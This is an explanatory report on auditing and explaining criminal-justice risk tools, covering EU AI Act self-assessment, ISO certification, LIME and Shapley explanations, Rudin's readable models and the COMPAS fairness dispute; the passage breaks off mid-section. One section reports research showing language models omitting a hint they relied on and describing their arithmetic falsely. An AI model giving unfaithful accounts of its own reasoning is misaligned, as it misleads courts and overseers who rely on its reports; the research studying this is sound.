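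The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that experts independent of both the agency and the vendor validate any system that poses a substantial risk, including any that influences bail, sentencing or parole. The experts should test the system on representative data, compare it with other approaches and share the results publicly. Agencies should also fully reassess these systems every year. The Council advises agencies to write audit rights into the contract before they buy, and to choose another vendor or reconsider using AI if the vendor refuses.

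The Council's advice is practical, since an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. But it is only advice, and a small county may not have a statistician or the money to hire one. The Council lists finding ways for smaller agencies to get independent expertise as future work. The national body that the Lords proposed would have avoided that problem by testing each tool once on behalf of all police forces, although it could easily have missed local differences.

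### What the law requires now

American law requires checks on some particular tools, but no general federal law requires courts or prisons to commission independent audits. Congress requires the attorney general to review and validate the federal PATTERN tool every year and publish the results. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years and look for bias. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion, so job applicants there have a protection that many defendants lack.

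Since October 2023, a statutory code in England and Wales has required laboratories to be accredited for much forensic work, including DNA profiling, and a court may take a breach of the code into account. No comparable scheme covers risk scores.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule, but it mostly lets providers assess themselves. A provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to use "internal control", with no outside assessor. Those points include law enforcement (point 6) and the administration of justice (point 8).

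Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how providers assess their own systems under the EU AI Act. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documents show the system meets the requirements, and that its development process matches those documents. It then declares that the system conforms and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. A CE mark on a parole tool will therefore not mean that anyone outside the provider has examined it.

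The rules for biometric systems such as facial recognition are stricter. A provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment, and a public regulator must do it if the police will use the system. A face-matching system could therefore need an outside assessment when a score that affects someone's release would not.

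The 2026 amendments rewrote the part of Article 43 on AI in regulated products but did not change the self-assessment rule for AI systems used in criminal justice. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to these systems, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

The duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union explains that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also applies the exemption for older systems to new units of the same type and model. If one unit is lawfully in use before the deadline, the provider can keep selling more without a new assessment, as long as the design stays the same.

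Another amendment may make outside audits harder. Under it, providers and users may process sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias, but only if no other party receives or gains access to the data. An auditor who needs to compare error rates by race would seem to need a different legal basis, or have to let the organisation run the comparison and then check its work. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents kept under the Act through the regulator that supervises the system. This gives them a basis for inspection, though the documents may not include the outcome records they would need.

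### Whether a regression counts as AI

These duties apply only if the tool is an AI system, which is still uncertain for many risk formulas. The Act's definition requires, among other things, a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec met the definition but that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which are used to assess men convicted of sex offences, did not.

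*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines the inspectorate's reasoning. OxRec's developers had records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, including whether and when each reoffended. They used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to find how each factor related to the chance of reoffending. The inspectorate called this machine learning because the weights came from the data. It exempted the other three tools because people had devised their scoring rules.

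Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this distinction because the three exempt tools also rest on statistical research. They think the exemption for human-made rules was meant for much simpler software, such as a database filter that finds last month's customers. They are also unsure how to classify OxRec. Its developers chose the factors and how to combine them, so the computer only estimated the weights, whereas a neural network finds combinations by itself. But some spam filters also estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call those machine learning.

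The Commission's guidelines have not settled whether risk tools based on logistic regression count as AI systems under the AI Act. The legal blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes a passage that excludes systems used to improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". On a quick reading, this seems to exempt any risk tool that uses logistic regression, as OASys does. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression is still covered when it is used in making decisions about people. *AI Act AI system definition and insurance* notes that the guidelines also suggest long-established use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This could be grounds for exempting many risk formulas,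 which are decades old.

The Irish group's reading seems better. Annex III lists tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending, and it would be odd to list them and then exempt the method most of them use. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission also places predictions about whether a specific person will commit a crime under that entry.

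But Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics, reaching ordinary formulas in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, which the Act singles out as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle the question. There is also a gap for tools that officers can fill in on paper, because a paper form is not machine-based. If a tool falls outside the definition, its provider does not even have to assess itself under the Act.

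### What an ISO certificate means

Organisations can also seek certification voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks and their effects on people, chooses controls, keeps records, and corrects failings. Kim and colleagues class the standard as guidance mainly for internal use, but an organisation can hire an outside certification body to check its compliance.

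ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001, including requirements for their auditors' competence. It adds to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, under which a certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. A company that sells risk tools would seek certification under 42001, and national accreditation bodies would use 42006 to help decide whether its certifier is fit to do the work.

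A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 means that auditors examined a sample of evidence and found that the organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope. A prison service choosing between vendors would know that a certified vendor had put someone in charge of AI risks and had a procedure for handling complaints and errors. It would still need to check the scope, since the certificate might cover the vendor's chatbot and not its parole tool.

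Even if the certificate's scope includes the parole tool, the auditors may not have tested its predictions. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between racial groups. A company could follow all its procedures, keep its certificate and still sell a tool that wrongly rates far more black prisoners than white prisoners as high risk. The vendor's certificate also doesn't cover the prison officers who enter the answers or the parole board that reads the score.

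## Whether a neural network can be explained, and whether one is needed

A defendant who relies on an audit or a certificate is trusting somebody else's examination of the system. He would need that trust less if an expert could tell him truthfully why the system gave him his result. The expert needs only the scoring sheet to explain a points score, but explaining a neural network takes a separate method, and researchers have spent a decade inventing such methods and testing whether their explanations are true. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts should avoid the problem by using models that people can read.

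Courts don't yet use deep networks for risk scores, so the question matters most for police tools that handle images and text. But researchers have tested readable alternatives mainly on risk scores, where the arithmetic is easy to follow.

### Three ways to explain one result

Suppose a neural network estimates that a young man with two previous convictions has a 0.80 chance of reoffending, and he asks why. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around a single case:

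1. A program makes several thousand variants of his record, each with some facts switched off.
2. It runs every variant through the network and notes the estimated risk.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to his real record.
4. It finds the short weighted sum of facts that best matches the network's estimates, counting errors on the closest variants most.

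The program looks for the sum g that minimizes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² while using only a few facts, where f(z) is the network's estimate for variant z, g(z) is the sum's estimate, and π(z) is the variant's weight. The man receives the list of facts in the sum and how much each one counts. The method relies on the idea that a curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. Ribeiro and his co-authors warned that if a model's results curve sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

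A second method borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's result among the facts that went into it. Suppose the network gives these estimates:

| Facts about the man | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither young nor previously convicted | 0.30 |
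| Previously convicted only | 0.50 |
| Young only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The risk starts at 0.30. Adding the convictions first raises it by 0.20, and then adding his youth raises it by another 0.30. If his youth comes first, it adds 0.10 and the convictions then add 0.40. The Shapley value of each factor is its average contribution over both orders, so the convictions get (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 and his youth gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.50.

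For n facts, the value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and f(S) is the model's estimate when it has only those facts. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

The two values don't show how the man's convictions and youth interact, which he might want to know. On their own, the convictions add 0.20 to his risk and his youth adds 0.10. The other 0.20 of the rise comes only from the combination, and the method splits it equally between them. A different network, in which convictions always added 0.30 and youth always added 0.20, would produce the same explanation. But once he was no longer young, the first network would lower his risk to 0.50 and the second only to 0.60.

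Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each fact a share and add the shares up, only Shapley values have three reasonable properties. Two of these are that the shares add up exactly to the result, and that a fact's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes more. Programs usually have to estimate the values, because n facts form 2ⁿ possible sets. Most models also can't run without a man's age, so when a set omits it, the program fills in other people's ages. It often treats the facts as unrelated, so it may run the network on an 18-year-old who has already spent 20 years in prison.

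The third method looks for a small change to the man's record that would have changed the result. If the prison labels everyone who scores 0.60 or above "high risk", one such counterfactual is that with two fewer convictions he would have scored 0.40 and avoided the label. Another is that an older man with the same convictions would have scored 0.50. Anyone with access to the network can verify both statements by running it again with those changes.

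*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* discusses three uses for such statements: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a different one in future. The last doesn't help the man much, since he can't undo a conviction, but he can contest his label if one of the convictions belongs to somebody else. Rudin objects that a result usually has many counterfactuals, and that the institution can't tell which is most useful because it doesn't know which change the person would find easiest. This is a good objection for loans, but it matters less when a prisoner already knows which entry is wrong and wants to find out whether it affected the result.

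### How well the explanations match the model

LIME explanations often fit poorly, even around the single case they are meant to describe. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the model's results near the case that LIME's simple sum reproduces. The median was 0.545, so a typical explanation missed nearly half of that variation, and 20.3% of explanations scored below 0.5.

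The same experiment suggests that the fit score is an incomplete check. When the researchers grouped numerical inputs into bands, the median fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545. But with three bands of equal width, the importance LIME gave to age shifted by more than its usual random variation, a change that an expert who reported only the fit would have missed.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that some random variation in LIME's explanations is unavoidable because the method relies on a random sample of variants. A prisoner who asked twice could get two different lists of reasons. The prison could fix the random sample so that he always got the same list, but this would not make the explanation more accurate.

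Shapley values have a problem that better sampling cannot fix. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at showing a user how the model behaves. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises with each missed court date up to the third, then levels off. A man who has missed four might get a large value for missed dates and would naturally conclude that missing one fewer would have lowered his estimate, even though it would have stayed the same.

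The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often. Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. A defence lawyer who wants to know whether a disputed conviction mattered should ask for the score to be recalculated without that conviction.

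Different methods also give different explanations of the same result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. Courts would then hear fewer conflicting explanations from experts, but explanations that agree could still be wrong. People can also deliberately design explanations to mislead, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026).

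### Whether explanations improve decisions

An imperfect explanation might still help someone notice a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether online messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were about atheism.

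They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its results, 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. This is encouraging, but the students had studied machine learning, and anybody could recognise the flaw in a picture, whereas a wrong weight on "attitude to authority" would be much harder to spot.

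Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. If explanations of risk scores affect judges the same way, they could be worse than no explanation.

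People don't necessarily use a model better when they can see how it works. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with only two factors were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when the advice was good, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

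An explanation must also improve on the score alone. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate prisoners' risk, showed them the score from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, and let them revise their estimates. The score made predictions more accurate in every group, and students and professionals in relevant fields did better than people recruited online. Nobody in these experiments faced the consequences of a real parole decision, but it seems that a score can help people predict reoffending without an explanation of how it was produced.

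### Language models and their stated reasons

A language model can write its own explanation, so it is especially important to distinguish a convincing account from a true one. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its result. For software that classifies legal documents, researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by masking the words it identifies as important. If the classification stays the same, those words probably didn't determine it.

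Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test on written reasoning for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. In police work, an officer's note that a suspect is "known to be violent" could realistically influence a model's summary of the evidence in the same way, and the model's account of how it wrote the summary might leave the note out.

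Other researchers try to explain a model by examining the network itself rather than what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation, whose units tend to respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those units affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for "Texas" were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". They confirmed the finding by swapping in units for "California", which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

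The method also showed that the model gave a false account of its arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined one pathway that estimated the total with another that computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from human explanations, separately from learning how to add.

These tools were still far from ready for court. Lindsey and colleagues said they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work, and police might ask a language model to summarise hundreds of pages. The readable version is also an approximation of the network, so the question of fidelity arises again. Researchers can partly test how faithful it is by changing the network and seeing whether the output changes as they predicted.

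A court could rely on several checks that don't require a full explanation of the system. An expert could run the same version of the system on the same evidence, then run it again with a disputed entry corrected. Lawyers could compare a summary with the statement it summarises, and a witness could say how often the system makes mistakes on similar material. Language models often produce different text from the same input, so the police would need to keep the original text and settings.

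A court could not safely treat LIME weights or Shapley values as the reason for a result, and it should disregard a language model's description of its own reasoning unless someone has tested that description. A judge is expected to apply her stated reasons to the next defendant too, but nothing ensures that a language model will apply the reasons it gave in one case to the next.

### Rudin's case for readable models

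Rudin would not try to improve these explanations. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, a court could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

An explanation can reproduce a model's results and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the American data she has worked with, a second model could reproduce the first one's results fairly well with the rule that a man is high risk "because he is black". A judge who read this as an explanation would believe something false about the first model. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it used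 a statistical model that included race to draw conclusions about how COMPAS worked.

Explanations can also leave out too much. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that affected a neural network's result. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky in which almost the same areas are highlighted to explain why it might show a husky as to explain why it might show a flute. The highlighting shows which areas affected the result, but not how the network used them.

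Rudin also argues that a readable formula helps the judges who use the scores. Judges often know things that are not in the database, such as how brutal a crime was. If they can read the formula, they can see whether it already counts the seriousness of the offence, and so avoid counting it twice or leaving it out. Rudin says that COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

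Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error. With five answers, the figure is about 5%. Rudin applies this argument to COMPAS, but its developer has said that the full questionnaire serves several purposes and that the risk score uses only six of its items. The concern is greater for RisCanvi, which has 43 items. At the same error rate, about 35% of its forms would contain at least one mistake.

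Rudin disputes the common argument that courts must accept some opacity in exchange for better predictions. She calls this trade-off a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and previous arrests. In her experience, different algorithms perform about equally well on such data, and a readable model can even perform better because people notice errors in the data and fix them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data after reading the results improved performance significantly.

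She also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. When an outcome is hard to predict, many different models do about equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Finding that model can take a lot of computing, and companies have little reason to look for it because they can't easily charge for a formula that fits on a card.

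Rudin therefore suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### The evidence from recidivism

The best-known evidence for short formulas comes from Broward County in Florida, where ProPublica had obtained defendants' COMPAS scores and later arrests. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, built a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that the two were also nearly identical on the study's measures of bias.

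Rudin reports that a list of three rules does as well as COMPAS on data from the same county. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list with the best balance of accuracy and length. Anyone reading the rules can see that a 19-year-old man arrested for the first time gets the worse prediction because of his age and sex alone. A court would probably reject the list for that reason, which supports Rudin's point that readers can challenge a model like this.

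Matching COMPAS is a low standard, however, since COMPAS is wrong about a third of the time. A better test compares readable models with the most powerful black boxes on the same data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this with 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. It covers six kinds of reoffending, predicted over six months and over two years, and measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not.

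The best readable model and the best black box differed by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points in Broward, depending on the crime and the period, and by 0.4 to 1.5 points in Kentucky. Rudin, one of the researchers, was testing her own theory, but the team published its code and offered other researchers the Broward data on request.

But the shortest models did not do best. One Broward table gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and having any charge in the last three years. A total of 0 means a 12% risk of reoffending within two years, and a total of 3 means 73%. In Kentucky, models this short did worse than the other readable ones, and slightly worse than the PSA at predicting general reoffending over two years. One of the stronger readable models there used 28 yes-or-no conditions based on 14 facts, which a lawyer could work through with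 a calculator but few defendants would.

Where the data came from mattered more than how complicated the model was. When Wang and colleagues used black-box models trained in Kentucky to predict general reoffending within two years in Broward, the models lost 3.5 to 6 points. Readable models trained in Broward lost 4.6 to 12 points in Kentucky. A county that wants better predictions would probably gain more from collecting its own records than from buying a neural network.

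Two facts about a person are not always enough. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) used records from two other American states that included ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts improved their model's ranking of people by risk, though they hardly changed how often its yes-or-no predictions were right. The model was a logistic regression, so the improvement came from more information and didn't require a black box.

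Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, compared several models on parole records from Georgia and found trade-offs between the three qualities; no model was best on all three. This counts against a claim that readable models are never less accurate or fair, but Rudin denies only that there must be a trade-off. For risk scores, the differences measured in other studies look small enough that a court should have to explain why it wants the black box.

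### Rebuilding RisCanvi

Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021), in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning*, used records of 2,027 released prisoners to compare several machine-learning models with the original hand-made formula of RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalonia. Logistic regression did better than a neural network, with an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.73 for reoffending in general. The old formula scored 0.72 and 0.70. Only 146 of the prisoners had committed a new violent offence, which is very few for a neural network to learn from, so a different model could have done best on a larger dataset.

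Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used a much larger dataset, covering 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They trained a points score and a black box made of many decision trees built one after another, which an outside audit had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement. They tested both on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom a model labels correctly.

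| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted decision trees | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Points score | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of several points scores | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The points score comes within a percentage point of the trees in balanced accuracy, as Rudin would predict. Whether either is better than RisCanvi, the current tool, depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. About 1,340 of the people in the test did not go back to prison for a new crime. RisCanvi wrongly flagged about 70 of them, and the points score would have flagged about 575. The points score would have missed about 90 reoffenders, compared with about 460 for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error, but a legislature might reasonably weigh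 them differently.

Singh and Castillo also made sure that progress in prison could not raise a prisoner's risk score. Of RisCanvi's 43 items, 23 can change over time, such as a prisoner's level of education. The researchers coded every item so that a higher value meant more risk and then allowed only zero or positive points. Improving on an item therefore lowers the score, or leaves it unchanged if the formula gives that item no points. A prison should therefore check that the courses it offers address items that carry points.

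The rule seems to do little harm to predictive performance. Singh (2025), in *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, reported that constraints of this kind preserved it, but Castillo supervised this master's thesis, so it isn't independent confirmation. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) sets a similar rule for models trained on the Broward data, that a past felony should never add less risk than a misdemeanour. Neither rule requires a readable model. Singh and Castillo imposed theirs on the decision trees as well, so a prison could promise that progress won't raise a score even if nobody can follow the rest of the calculation.

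Their results also reveal a difficulty for Rudin. They found 78 points-based formulas that were about equally accurate, many of which gave quite different points to the same items. Any two of them gave a randomly chosen person the same rating 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people at least one of the 78 gave a different rating from the others. A man in that group could receive a perfectly faithful explanation of why he was rated high risk, even though an equally good formula would have rated him low. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the formula that makes most sense to them, but the man might reasonably ask why they should choose one that rates him high risk.

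Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score any of the formulas produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They tested predictions from a single prison system, and nobody has tried the policy in real parole decisions.

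### Faces, voices and DNA

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables, where each entry is a meaningful fact. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so no short points score could use pixels to recognise a face. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, and that deep networks perform much better on images.

Rudin still thinks that developers can make image networks more readable. She helped develop one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a known sparrow, then add up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the network's actual calculation, not a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from.

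This explains the network only partly, because it still computes similarity through many layers. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that what the network scores as similar can differ from what a person sees as similar. A defendant whom such a system had matched to a suspect's photograph could see which parts of the two faces it had paired, but not why it had scored them as similar.

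People can check the results of some of these tools without understanding the calculation. If police software transcribes an interview, a lawyer can listen to the recording. A face match is harder to check by eye, since people also confuse similar faces, but testers can run the system on thousands of photographs of people whose identities are known and count its mistakes. The test photographs need to resemble the image in the case, because the error rate on passport photographs is a poor predictor of the error rate on blurred images from a street camera.

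The main probabilistic genotyping programs, which interpret DNA mixtures, use explicit statistical models rather than neural networks, but they run long simulations that nobody could follow by hand. Some newer laboratory software also uses neural networks to separate real peaks in the DNA signal from noise. Simpler methods discard much of the information in a faint or mixed sample, including information that might clear a suspect. A rule that allowed only short, readable calculations would therefore exclude some good evidence, including some that could help innocent defendants.

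Laboratories can test DNA software by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program gets the right answer, and they can repeat the test with fainter samples or more contributors until it fails. Nobody can test predictions of reoffending this way, because the outcome takes years to appear and can't be observed for people kept in prison. A court therefore has better grounds for accepting a DNA program it can't follow than for accepting a black-box risk score, especially when a readable score predicts about as well.

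## Whether an audit can show that a tool is fair

Laboratories can test DNA software on samples whose contributors they know. Auditors can't test a risk score for fairness in the same way, because people disagree about what a fair score would look like. The longest dispute over what counts as fair began in 2016 with an adversarial audit of COMPAS.

### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was black and 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, who was white and 41, had shoplifted some tools and had already been to prison for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any tool makes some mistakes like these, so the journalists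 also checked thousands of other scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, nearly 4% contained errors. The journalists counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

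COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and the journalists grouped the two as "higher risk". They had enough follow-up data on 7,214 people, most of them black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
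| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of "higher risk" people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The third row gives the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The journalists also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal record, charge and later reoffending, and concluded that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

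### The developer's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. Its defence relied on the last row of the table, which shows that the label meant much the same for both groups. This matters to a judge, who has to interpret the label without knowing who will reoffend. Statisticians call the figure in that row the positive predictive value, and call it predictive parity when the figure is equal across groups.

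Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that when only high scores were counted, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk, up from nearly twice as likely. The false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio grew even though the gap in percentage points shrank.

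Some outside researchers agreed with the company. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp compared how often white and black defendants in each risk band reoffended. The rates were 29% for white and 35% for black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

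Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested these scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scores on people awaiting trial, so an audit of their effects there had to include those people.

### Mistakes in the data and the regression

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the dataset that other researchers had missed for three years. ProPublica's journalists had records only up to spring 2016, so they could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. They dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

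The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. But it weakens Northpointe's defence, because the share of "higher risk" people who reoffended drops to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, widening the gap from about four points to six. Just over half of the white defendants labelled "higher risk" did not reoffend.

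The mistake matters well beyond this dispute. Atkinson and Casagrande report that 79% of the studies they reviewed concluded that AI can or does contribute to biased risk assessment, but they warn that this result depends heavily on the Broward data. Researchers still use the uncorrected file, which includes 998 people who should not be in it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applied a new statistical method to that file and reports a significant difference in how well COMPAS predicts for black and white defendants, but a more rigorous test can't make up for the error in the data.

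ProPublica's regression has a different weakness in how it handles age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe's documents describe a straight-line relationship between age and score, but in Broward the scores seemed to fall steeply with each year of age among young people and more slowly later. When they subtracted this curve, the scores no longer clearly depended on race. They say ProPublica assumed a straight line, although ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands. The objection probably still holds, since the youngest band groups 18-year-olds with 24-year-olds.

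Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the severity of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants' odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times those of white defendants before the adjustment and 1.7 times after it. Her model treated the effect of age as linear, so age may also explain some of the remaining gap. Rudin and colleagues found that a model that used only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. False positive rates do differ by race, but that difference does not show that a tool uses race.

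### Why both sides could be right

Four quantities describe how a tool treats a group:

- p is the share of the group who reoffend, also called the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged.

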